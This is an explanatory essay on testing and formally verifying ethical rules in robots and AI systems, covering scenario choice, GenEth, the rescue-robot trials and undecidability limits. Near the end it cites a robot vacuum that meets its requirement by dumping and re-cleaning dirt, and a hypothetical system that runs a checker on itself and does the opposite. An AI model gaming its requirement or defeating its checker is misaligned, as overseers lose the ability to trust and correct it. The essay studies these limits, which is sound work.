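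Participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to approve, so they were right more often than not about valid rules but wrong more often than not about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. These mistakes matter most for sign-off, because the rules seem acceptable but permit the outcome everyone wanted to avoid. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

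Some of the rules appeared as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees, and no format significantly improved accuracy. The English was a fairly literal translation of the symbols, so a good explanation of what the rules would lead to might have worked better. HERA can already produce something similar. The robot Immanuel, which runs HERA, can tell a person that double effect forbids a lie because lying would use a bad means. If a home gave this kind of explanation for leaving the lights off in a fire, a parent would see the fault immediately. But she would get that explanation only if somebody had thought to ask about a fire at night, and asking about a described situation is scenario testing.

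Training would probably help a little. Participants who reported more familiarity with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect). Siu and colleagues also review earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues, in which even computer scientists trained in a formal language sometimes relied on everyday habits of reasoning. Short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. The best predictor of accuracy was years of experience, which a family choosing a smart home isn't going to acquire.

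The experiment is limited as evidence about ethics. Participants judged robot plans in a game after a brief introduction and could not question the people who wrote the rules, whereas a real sign-off might take weeks and include discussion. On the other hand, every question had an objectively correct answer, and the positions were small enough to fit on a screen. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed that people could easily interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

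Another problem is that even approvers who understand everything may not represent everyone affected. In their ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues ask who counts as a stakeholder, who is left out, and when society's values should take precedence over an individual's. Parents can approve the rules for their own home, but a babysitter or overnight guest who had no say in those rules may also depend on them in a fire.

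### What one property would have caught

The Juno paper's property that the home must evacuate in any fire would have exposed the problem without anyone studying the principle of double effect. If a developer checked this property on the home that follows double effect, the model checker would return a counterexample in which there is a fire, it is dark and the home does nothing. With the printed numbers, it could also return a counterexample with a fire at noon. The property would still fail after the developer moved the cost to electricity, so she would know the repair was incomplete.

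This property is also much easier to approve than the rules. A parent can say that the home should evacuate in a fire without knowing what a but-for cause is. Stakeholders could sensibly approve such properties along with the rules, but their approval would still not be enough, because somebody would have to check whether the rules satisfy the properties.

The property has a loophole, because it requires only that the home attempt an evacuation. Suppose a developer fixes the fault by letting evacuation override the ethical reasoner but forgets about the lights. The home now sounds the alarm in the dark, people can't see the way out, and the proof succeeds. A better property would require the result:

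□ ( fire → ◇ people leave the house )

The model already contains the mechanism that people leave only if they can see, so a search would find the missing lights.

Even this version covers only fires. If somebody falls on the stairs at night and needs light to get help, the fourth condition again prevents the home from turning the lights on whenever having them on counts as bad. Checking a property about evacuation would not reveal this, so somebody would have to think of the fall as well.

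## Which scenarios show that the rules are right

Nobody can think of every situation like the fall on the stairs, so a tester has to decide which scenarios are worth testing. A scenario helps to show that a set of rules is right only if rival sets of rules would choose differently in it, because otherwise the wrong rules would pass too. People must also agree on the answer, or nobody can say which rules have passed.

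A scenario helps show that the rules are right if people agree on what the robot should do and the rules a developer might write lead to different actions. Suppose a person who has given no orders walks towards the hot machine, and the robot can stop them at no risk to itself. Everybody agrees that it should, but almost any rules a developer might write would have that result. If two people walk towards two machines and the robot can reach only one of them, a rule that favours children and a rule that favours the nearer person may lead to different actions, but people disagree about who should come first. The scenario with the engineer on her way to the switch meets both conditions. Under Asimov's ranking the robot blocks her, under a ranking with an exception for competent engineers it lets her through, and hardly anyone would want it in her way.

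Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, treat the first condition mathematically. They look for a "driver's test" that a person could give to any agent to verify, with as few questions as possible, that its values match the person's own. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of questions is enough for an infinite set of environments. Their standard is one person's values, so they don't need several people to agree.

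### What famous dilemmas can reveal

The trolley problem meets the first condition because a rule that minimises deaths requires diverting the trolley and a rule against killing bystanders forbids it. It fails the second because people have never agreed on the answer. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, consider such dilemmas less interesting as benchmarks for another reason. Philosophers use them to expose the weaknesses of a moral theory, but nobody expects a machine to compare theories, since its developers usually choose one before deploying the machine.

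Bjørgen and colleagues prefer two other types of dilemma. In a common-sense dilemma, the answer is obvious to people but not to a machine. Their example is a system that must choose between baking its user a cake and killing them. Everyone agrees that it should bake the cake, so the scenario meets the second condition. But it rules out only systems that don't count killing as bad, so it is a sensible first test but a poor way to choose between two serious proposals.

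A machine-ethics dilemma arises only because a machine makes the decision. Terrorists have driven hijacked lorries into crowds, and an automated system could prevent this by taking control from the driver whenever people are in the way. But then anyone could stop a lorry by standing in front of it and overpower the driver. Rules that always stop the lorry for people and rules that account for the driver's safety would lead to different decisions. People may disagree about the general question, but a tester can add facts to the scenario until they agree. For example, most people would not let a driver accelerate into a street market but would accept a lorry reversing away from an armed gang on an empty road.

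Disputed dilemmas can still show what sort of rules a system follows, which is useful when a manufacturer keeps its program secret. One dilemma is rarely enough. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues that dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several reveal little or nothing about utilitarian judgement in people, and similar caution seems wise with machines. A pair of dilemmas is better. Bjørgen and colleagues mention a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for her organs, which to a utilitarian is the same choice as the trolley problem. A system that diverts the trolley and approves the surgery is probably counting lives, but if it diverts the trolley and forbids the surgery, it must be using some further rule. Because most people reject the surgery, that case can also test whether the rules are right.

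### How many rankings pass

In the forced-landing example, one can count how many rival rankings a scenario eliminates, although Dennis and Fisher don't. Their policy puts people first, then animals, the aircraft and property. As mentioned earlier, 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings would give the same choices. Each published plan puts people at risk, or property, or nothing, so only the order of people and property matters. Some of those 12 rankings put the aircraft ahead of people.

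To eliminate the other 11, the tester needs scenarios that compare neighbours in the ranking.

| Comparisons passed so far | Rankings left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| People or property (the published plans) | 12 |
| Also people or animals | 8 |
| Also animals or the aircraft | 3 |
| Also the aircraft or property | 1 |

The last three comparisons would be enough without the published one, because together they imply it. Two would not be enough, because they would leave some pair of neighbouring principles uncompared, and swapping that pair would change none of the results. In general, confirming a ranking of n principles takes n − 1 comparisons, so seven would single out one ranking of eight principles from the 40,320 possible. Discovering an unknown ranking can take more. Four principles have 24 possible rankings, and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16, so it can take five comparisons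 to find the right one.

People may not agree on the comparisons needed. Most would land an aircraft among cattle rather than among people, but they are less likely to agree about whether to wreck an expensive aircraft to spare a sheep. If they agree on everything else, two rankings remain, and no scenario can settle which is right, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

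This method also assumes that the system uses a strict ranking. ETHAN's policies may rank principles equally, which raises the number of possible rankings to 75. Of these, 31 pass the published scenario. The three neighbouring comparisons still leave only one ranking, as long as the model checker treats ties as free choices.

Plans that violate several principles are a harder problem. Dennis and Fisher write that ETHAN favours plans with the fewest violations "both in number and in gravity", which leaves unclear what happens when number and gravity conflict. The next table compares four ways of handling this. The scores are 4 for people, 3 for animals, 2 for the aircraft and 1 for property. All four methods lead to the same choice whenever each plan violates just one principle, so the earlier comparisons don't show how they differ.

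| Plan A puts at risk | Plan B puts at risk | Worst violation first | Fewest violations first | Lowest total score | Worst violation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Animals, aircraft and property | B | A | A (4 against 6) | B |
| People | Aircraft and property | B | A | B (4 against 3) | B |
| Aircraft | Aircraft and property | A | A | A (2 against 3) | Tie |

These three scenarios distinguish all four methods. Most people would probably choose B, B and A, which matches "worst violation first", the method in the earlier conference paper about ETHAN. But that method ignores severity, so it fails another scenario on which nearly everyone would agree. It ranks landing in a field with one person the same as landing in a field with 50 people, and reordering the four principles would not change that.

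### Where to look for scenarios

Few systems have rules as tidy as a list of four principles, so testers need other ways to find informative scenarios, such as starting with law and policy. For the self-driving car and the ambulance, Akintunde and colleagues suggest first generating situations in which a particular rule of the road applies, for instance one from Britain's Highway Code. If an ambulance approaches, the next lane is free and the car doesn't move over, the tester has found a fault. The law supplies an answer that most people accept, but this test can't distinguish between two sets of rules that both include the law, because both will pass.

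Scenarios in which principles conflict, such as those in which the car can give way only by hitting something, are more likely to distinguish right rules from wrong ones. Each scenario tests which principle the rules put first, though the law may not specify which should come first.

Experts can supply cases from experience, as the pilot and the navigator did for ETHAN. They are especially good at remembering situations a programmer would never have met. Their answers carry some authority, although people outside the profession may disagree with them.

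Another method is to compare two scenarios that differ in one fact. *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) describes a care robot whose elderly user has told it never to enter the bathroom. The robot is also supposed to look after her and record information about her health every two minutes. Her visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five. The robot has to decide how long to wait before it breaks the rule and checks on her. The tester can keep the waiting time fixed and vary only whether the user is healthy, prone to falling or living with Alzheimer's disease. If the robot behaves the same way in every case, it is probably ignoring a fact that matters.

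Nobody wants the robot to come in after three minutes, and hardly anyone would want it to stay outside for two hours. These two scenarios rule out both a robot that puts its recording schedule first and one that always obeys the privacy rule. People will disagree about the times in between. If the lengths of her visits follow a bell curve, a robot that enters after 15 minutes will interrupt about 16 per cent of ordinary visits, and one that enters after 20 minutes will interrupt about 2 per cent. Which is better depends on how much she values her privacy and how dangerous a delay would be.

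Metamorphic relations, which state how a choice should change when a fact changes, can help with these disputed middle cases. For example, the robot should never wait longer for a user who is prone to falling than for one who isn't. People can accept this without agreeing on exactly how long the robot should wait. Akintunde and colleagues suggest such relations when a complete ethical model isn't possible because there are too few examples or stakeholders disagree. However, a robot that never enters also satisfies the relation, so the tester still needs the two-hour scenario.

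A program can also search for near-ties, situations in which the system's rules rate two actions almost equally. Akintunde and colleagues propose using optimisation algorithms that pursue several goals at once. Suppose the care robot scores entering the bathroom at −10 and leaving an injured person on the floor at −100. The two options tie when it estimates a 10 per cent chance of injury. The search would look for situations near that point, and the tester would ask people what the robot should do. If everyone says it should obviously go in, the penalty for entering is too high. Near-ties are therefore most useful when people find the choice easy. If people find it difficult too, the values may be about right.

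Finally, the tester can cover combinations of facts systematically. A set of scenarios has t-wise coverage if every combination of values for any t facts appears in at least one scenario. With three yes-or-no facts about the smart home, four scenarios are enough for pairwise coverage (t = 2).

| Scenario | Fire | Presents to wrap | Children noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
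| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The reduction grows quickly with the number of facts. With ten such facts, six well-chosen scenarios cover every pair and 12 cover every triple, compared with 1,024 for every combination. People could judge six or 12 cases in an afternoon. But the four scenarios in the table would miss the fault described earlier, in which the home turns on the games console instead of evacuating, because that fault occurs only when all three facts are true.

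Akintunde and colleagues suggest applying t-wise coverage to choices between conflicting actions. In the forced landing, this would mean comparing all six pairs of principles. If the aircraft uses a strict ranking, three of these comparisons are redundant. If it doesn't, those three may reveal a loop, such as risking property rather than the aircraft, the aircraft rather than animals, and animals rather than property.

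### Starting from values

Most of these methods vary rules or situations that somebody has already written down. Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, starts from general values, which he calls tenets, such as "do no harm". He doesn't think anyone can usefully formalise a tenet directly. His process turns it into specific properties that a model checker can test:

1. The designer negates the tenet, for example to "the person comes to harm".
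2. She asks how this could happen and uses knowledge of the setting to list more specific ways.
3. She also consults a diagram of the system's goals and subgoals, and adds missing goals or gathers more knowledge if she gets stuck.
4. She repeats this until each item is specific enough to write as a formula.
5. She negates the formulas, which gives the properties that the system must satisfy.

Winikoff works through an example with a care robot. A person could come to harm by not staying healthy, which could happen if they don't eat enough, which he defines as having fewer than three meals a day. Since the robot can help by issuing reminders, the property for lunch is

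□ ( time(lunch) → eating(lunch) ∨ ○ remind(lunch) )

The circle means "at the next step", so at lunchtime either the person must already be eating or the robot must remind them at the next step. Other properties require the robot to follow the person or inform somebody when the person leaves the house, and to send an alert in an emergency. If the person has not had a drink for two hours, the robot must remind them every 15 minutes.

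After each step, the designer asks whether the list is complete. Winikoff suggests, for example, that enough food, enough drink and the right medicine might not guarantee good health, because people also need exercise and company. The same question could have helped with the smart home, because a designer who asked how people might come to harm there at night would have a fair chance of thinking of the stairs as well as the fire.

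The properties depend on what the designer assumes. Winikoff assumes that a person who gets a reminder will act on it, and admits that this assumption is too strong. A robot could remind somebody about every meal, see them eat nothing, and still satisfy the property for lunch. A scenario in which the person ignores the reminder would reveal this problem.

Scenarios can also reveal mistakes in the formulas. Winikoff's property for medicine is, in effect,

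□ ( issued(M) ∧ prescribed(M′) → M = M′ )

The formula is supposed to stop the robot from handing out the wrong medicine. But if a patient has prescriptions for two medicines, whichever one the robot issues differs from the other, so the formula forbids both. A robot that never issues medicine also satisfies the formula. Testing it on a patient with two prescriptions would reveal the first problem.

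Winikoff calls the process an early sketch and leaves open whether other designers could use it and how well it finds the important properties. He also leaves open what to do when goals conflict, such as when the person tells the robot to stop reminding them to drink.

### Learning principles from cases

Rules can also be derived from expert cases. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a program that works out ethical principles through dialogue with ethicists. They maintain that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so GenEth learns only from cases with an agreed answer.

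In one example, a car's automated controls must decide whether to take over from the driver. The ethicist scores both options on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. GenEth subtracts the worse option's scores from the better option's.

| Case | Better option | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
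|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts in and out of lane, with nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Driver brakes for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | Take over | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
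| Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Driver does not brake for a person ahead | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GenEth starts with a principle that accepts every possible preference. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle accepts the ethicists' preferences and rejects the opposite ones. After the first case, an option is preferable if its score for autonomy is no more than 1 below the other's. The second case doesn't fit, because the better option scores 2 lower for autonomy. GenEth therefore adds an alternative condition, that the option scores at least 1 higher for staying in lane. It also tightens the original condition by requiring that the option score no more than 1 lower for staying in lane as well.

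The program also looks for contradictions between cases, which can reveal a fact missing from the rules. Suppose an ethicist scored the hospital case and an ordinary case of speeding only on autonomy and speed, and gave them the same scores. The verdicts would be opposite, so GenEth would require the ethicist to identify a difference between the cases. The obvious difference is the danger to the passenger, which would become the basis for a new duty.

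After all six cases, the principle has five alternatives. An option is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher for staying in lane, preventing collisions, or preventing imminent harm. The other two alternatives combine several conditions.

This principle contradicts itself in a simple scenario that isn't among the six. A driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and the automated controls could swerve into a clear lane. The principle prefers taking over because that better prevents harm, but it also prefers leaving the driver in control because that better keeps the car in its lane. The fault went unnoticed because staying in lane and preventing harm don't conflict in any of the six cases. The five duties form ten pairs, and only five of those pairs conflict in the table. Testing a conflict for all ten pairs would have exposed the problem, and adding the pedestrian case would have forced GenEth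 to revise the condition about lanes. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases is incomplete and that more cases would probably refine it.

GenEth also produced the care robot's 13-region principle. Dennis and Fisher explain that each region is a range of score differences within which the principle prefers one action to another. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018), the robot represents its situation with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree then scores each of the robot's six actions on seven duties (Dennis and Fisher count eight). Ten facts allow at most 1,024 situations, so a program could list the robot's choices in all of them and check for unexpected ones.

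### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles by comparing the system's answers with those of ethicists. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for comparing a machine with a person. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, deciding whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) matched the system's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system.

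This is encouraging, but the panel included the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. Also, 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned. The program reproduces the answers to those cases by design, so on these questions the panel was assessing the original verdicts. That is a useful check on the expected choices, but it doesn't show whether the principle extends to new cases.

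Only 11 questions were new, so 44 of the 140 answers came from outside ethicists considering new cases. With 88 per cent agreement overall, agreement on those 44 could be anywhere from 61 to 100 per cent. The panel also did not see the scenario with the pedestrian and the clear lane. The two new driving questions were about mild speeding and a hay bale with no vehicle behind.

Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features. Rewording could remove real ambiguities, but it would also tell the ethicists which facts to consider. They would then be less likely to notice if a relevant fact was missing from the rules.

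The same risk arises whenever one group of experts writes both the rules and the tests. Liao and colleagues report that the project ethicist developed the care robot's seven duties and provided the examples from which the program learned to score each action. Privacy is not one of the seven, although respect for autonomy may cover part of it. If the same ethicist wrote the scenarios, they might never include a patient behind a closed bathroom door. The robot approaches patients who have not moved for some time, so it could pass every test and still walk in on someone in the bath.

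Ramanayake and Nallur, who had no part in designing that robot, thought of the bathroom. Developers could get this kind of independence by asking one group to write the rules and another, which hasn't seen them, to write the scenarios. Even then, two panels of ethicists may share the blind spots of their profession, so it makes sense to include nurses and patients. When the groups disagree, the developers won't know at first whether someone has made a mistake or the groups have different values, but they will know what to discuss.

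### Attempts at shared examples

Independent scenarios would be easier to obtain if the field had a shared collection. Bjørgen and colleagues built a prototype of one, a searchable online database to which researchers could add dilemmas. Each entry has room for a description, the available actions, the relevant features and a version in formal logic. They began with machine-ethics dilemmas from the literature and hoped other researchers would add more.

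Testing two systems on the same story does not ensure that the tests are equivalent. ETHAN needs a list of the principles that each plan violates, GenEth needs scores for duties, and HERA needs causes, intentions and utilities. Someone has to translate the story into each form, and the translation can determine the result. In the smart-home scenario, the outcome depended partly on whether the cost of the lights applied to the lights or to the electricity.

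Ramanayake and Nallur argue that most dilemmas in the AI ethics literature, including those of Bjørgen and colleagues, are not enough to test what they call pro-social rule breaking. This means deliberately breaking a rule for somebody's benefit, as when a lecturer waives the penalty for late work after a death in the student's family. They consider this ability necessary but not sufficient for systems that need to make human-like decisions. Testing it requires scenarios with several contexts and stakeholders. In a variation on the bathroom dilemma, the user goes into another patient's bedroom. The user hasn't declared the room private, but the other patient dislikes having the robot there. The tester can add relatives, care workers and doctors to make the case more complex. Ramanayake and Nallur later described an implementation in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot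 Environment* (2023).

The field still lacked accepted benchmarks in 2025. To help it develop them, Dennis proposed five categories of example: choosing between people, animals and property; moral competence; trade-offs between values; breaking norms or rules; and privacy. She also listed three complications: uncertainty, planning and ethical situational awareness. The forced landing belongs to the first category, and the bathroom dilemma involves both privacy and rule breaking. These categories could help a tester notice that a set of scenarios contains no privacy cases, but somebody still has to find cases in each category where rival rules give different answers and people agree on the right one.

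The next obvious venue for this work is FEAR, a workshop on formal ethical agents and robots, which will be held in Manchester on 3 November 2026. Its call for papers covers specifying and verifying ethical reasoning but does not list shared benchmarks.

If the field agrees on a benchmark, developers will be able to write or train their systems to pass it, and a pass will then mean as little as GenEth's success on its own training cases. The organisers could reduce this problem by publishing a few examples from each category and keeping the rest secret until a system is ready for testing.

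## What exhaustive checking leaves out

A model checker tries every case in its model, so nobody has to select scenarios, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the model. Two studies of the same robot design show how much can depend on that decision. The robot may deliberately collide with a person to stop them falling into a hole. One study ran it in an arena, and the other checked it on a grid.

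### The robot in the arena

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that simulates each of its possible next actions and scores the outcome for itself and for a nearby person. Being safe scores 0, a low-speed collision scores 4, and falling into a hole scores 10. In the paper's example, the person is walking towards the hole and the robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
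|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest score for the person. Here it moves to the right and bumps into the person.

The researchers tried this with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square. The robot playing the person could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but turned away from anything that came close. Every half-second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible moves, each up to ten seconds ahead. With only one robot playing a person in the arena, the rescuer succeeded in every run.

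They then added another "person", the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times.

| "People" saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The rescuer therefore saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs. The 14 complete failures are surprising because it had time to save somebody. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that the explanation came from the videos. The robot "dithers". It starts towards one "person", detects the danger to the other, changes course and reaches neither. Winfield (2025) describes a run in which it could easily have intercepted one of them, but both fell in.

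The software kept no memory of its previous choice, so it compared the options from scratch every half-second. In ten seconds the rescuer could travel at most a metre and the "people" 0.7 metres, which left little chance to make up lost time. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the software sometimes detected danger to one "person" first, and the rescuer was already on its way before the software detected danger to the other.

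The researchers chose not to add a rule for deciding whom to save because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. Their caution is reasonable for rules that favour one person over another. But a rule to finish one rescue before starting the next would favour nobody in particular, and it would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures.

### The same design on a grid

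In 2015, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, rewrote the design as a program that a model checker could examine. To keep the number of states finite, they replaced the arena with a grid of 5 by 5 squares. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, while each person has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The program predicts that anyone on a square next to the hole will fall in.

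The decision rule also changed. The robots in the arena had added up weighted scores for reaching their goal and for the danger to everyone. The new program considers harm to people first, and harm to the robot only to break a tie. This is closer to the design the original paper describes, but it means the model checker examined neither the arena nor the software from the trials.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its destination. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because on the grid somebody sometimes does. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and the person, and the robot would fall in before it got there. So they gave the robot two further beliefs, that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, and proved a weaker property for each of the two people:

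□ ( B(danger) ∧ B(path) → □ ¬B(fallen) )

Whenever the robot believes that the person is in danger and within reach, it will never afterwards believe that they have fallen.

The published formula has a bracket in a different place, so it applies only to runs in which the person is in danger and within reach from beginning to end. Nobody is in danger at the start, so there are no such runs, and any robot would satisfy the formula. The explanation beside the formula gives the stronger version, so this is probably a notation error.

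The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, Person 1 never falls, and Person 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875.

| Outcome | Arena, 33 runs | Grid, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody falls | 9% | 28% |
| One falls | 48% | 72% |
| Both fall | 42% | 0% |

### Why person 1 was always safe

The robot's priorities do not favour person 1. At the start nobody is in danger, so the robot moves as close to its destination as it safely can. The program always picked the same far corner. From there, whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole lay between the robot and person 2.

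Dennis and colleagues recognise this as an artefact. They say the outcome would have been different if the program had chosen at random among squares equally far from the hole. As with the tied plans in the forced landing, a developer could avoid the artefact by making the choice between those squares a free choice.

The artefact also removed from the model the dilemma in which the real robot failed in 14 of 33 runs. The grid has two people and one rescuer, but when both people are in danger, one is always out of reach, so the rescuer never has to choose between them. This allowed the researchers to prove the property for both people, which they had not necessarily expected.

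### Every case in the model

The search covered every case on the grid, but it could not have found the robot's dithering, however long it ran. On the grid, the robot can cross the whole space in one step, so it loses nothing by changing its decision. The grid also has no half-second delay between decisions and no variation in starting positions.

The trials had the opposite weakness. All 33 runs used nearly the same starting positions, with the hole ahead of both "people" and the rescuer free to approach either. If the runs were independent, 19 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 40 and 73 per cent, and that range applies only to that arrangement. The perfect record with one "person" also came from a single arrangement. The grid search found the blocked path because it included positions that the robot and the people could reach but that nobody had set up in the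 trials.

Dennis and colleagues also verified the decision-making component without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: a person falls, the robot falls, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. They proved that the component selects an action that lets a person fall only if every other action would too.

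This result still rests on a simplified description, although it does not depend on the far corner. The description records whether an action lets "a person" fall but not how many people fall, so no combination compares letting one person fall with letting two fall. The program adds up harm to people, so it would probably choose correctly if it received that information, but checking the property would not show whether it did. If the robot had time to save only one of two people, somebody would fall whatever it did, so it could stand still while both fell and satisfy the property. The robot could also satisfy the property while switching from one person to the other every half-second, because the property concerns one decision at a time.

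Errors can enter even where the model seems to contain the right facts. As Charisi and colleagues point out, a program can usually implement only one restricted interpretation of a term. On the grid, a person is in danger when they are next to the hole, whereas in the arena a "person" was in danger when the simulation predicted a fall within ten seconds. Someone standing safely beside the hole to look in would count as in danger on the grid but not in the arena, while someone running towards it from a distance would count as in danger in the arena but not on the grid. A proof about "danger" in one setting carries over to the other only if the two meanings agree in the cases that matter.

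### Two ways a verified agent fails

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) say that such a proof generally shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. They add that a verified agent can still do harm, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the agent may behave badly while meeting the requirements.

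For the second kind of failure, they use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it can meet this requirement by endlessly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. They add that nobody can straightforwardly prove a requirement is the right one, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no independent formal definition to prove it against.

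The rescue robot example shows both failures. It assumes that the robot can reach any square in one step, which no real robot can do. The requirement also fails to protect person 2. The researchers proved the property for her, yet she falls in 72 per cent of cases. The property protects only people the robot can reach, and the robot has already moved to a corner from which it can't reach her. A robot that always kept the hole between itself and everyone else would also satisfy the property.

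A better requirement would forbid the robot from moving anywhere from which it couldn't reach a person who might soon be in danger. The present design can't meet this requirement because it simulates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recognise when an action will leave the robot with only unethical actions to choose from.

Russell and colleagues also mention a mixture of the two failures, in which a requirement becomes harmful only when the assumptions fail. A collision scores 4 on the assumption that speed and risk are low. With a heavy robot and a frail person, the collision could be fatal, but a robot that followed the scores would still knock the person over to prevent a fall they might have survived.

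### What no algorithm can decide

Requirements about where the robot's actions will eventually lead are harder to check than requirements about a single decision. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) uses Rice's theorem (1953) to show that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it always behaves acceptably. He represents an agent as a program that receives perceptions and returns actions, and a standard of behaviour as the set of acceptable histories of perceptions and actions. He assumes that some histories are unacceptable and that the agent always has an acceptable action available.

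The theorem depends on Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for robots. They could take any computer program and build a robot that runs one step of it between actions. The robot behaves perfectly well while the program is running, but if the program ever finishes, the robot pushes the nearest person into the hole. The checker would approve this robot if the program runs forever and reject it otherwise. Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether any program ever finishes, so the checker cannot be an algorithm.

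*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same conclusion more directly. It describes a hypothetical system that contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

These arguments rule out a single method that works for every possible program, but a developer can still prove something about a particular program, as Jilk accepts. The component that Dennis and colleagues verified in isolation always finishes its calculation and had 65,536 possible combinations of inputs, so trying them all settles whether it has the property being checked. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should design for verification from the beginning, either by using systems that always finish or by building systems from proven parts in ways that preserve the proven property.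 They warn that putting such a system in a loop can destroy the guarantee, since the loop may never end, and suggest a fixed limit on the number of steps.

A checker can also be useful without being perfect. If it can answer "don't know", and the developer rejects every design that gets this answer, no unsafe design gets through, but the developer will also reject some safe ones.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether one can decide if a machine has a trait such as being moral. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as good behaviour as Jilk defines it. But if being moral also means acting from the right principles, as in Moor's description of explicit ethical agents, one machine might be moral and another not even though they behave identically, and the theorem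 would not apply directly. This makes little difference to a developer who mainly wants to know what the robot will do.

A decidable question can still be impractical to answer. Melo and colleagues note that a system with L bits of input has 2ᴸ possible inputs. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, more than 10³⁰. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, but this seems far too generous, because a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to get through them all.

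In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues by pointing out that a proof about one finite system does not carry over to a modified version of it. He argues that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every modification, whether the system will remain safe. The preprint is about hypothetical systems that rewrite themselves without limit, but Jilk concludes that for ordinary software, too, developers need a new proof after every change to the agent's code.

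### The cost of checking a plan

A plan is a finite sequence of actions, so it falls between a single decision and an arbitrary program. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) worked out how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible under different ethical principles.

| Principle | What the checker has to consider | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
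| Deontology: no action is bad in itself | Each action once | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm: the plan causes no harm | Every way of leaving out some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Every way of removing a bad effect from some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism: no reachable outcome is better | Every outcome the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law: no avoidable harm remains | Every other plan that might have avoided each harm | PSPACE-complete |

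"Polynomial time" means the work grows fairly slowly with the length of the plan. For the other two classes, every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and computer scientists generally believe PSPACE-complete problems are the harder of the two.

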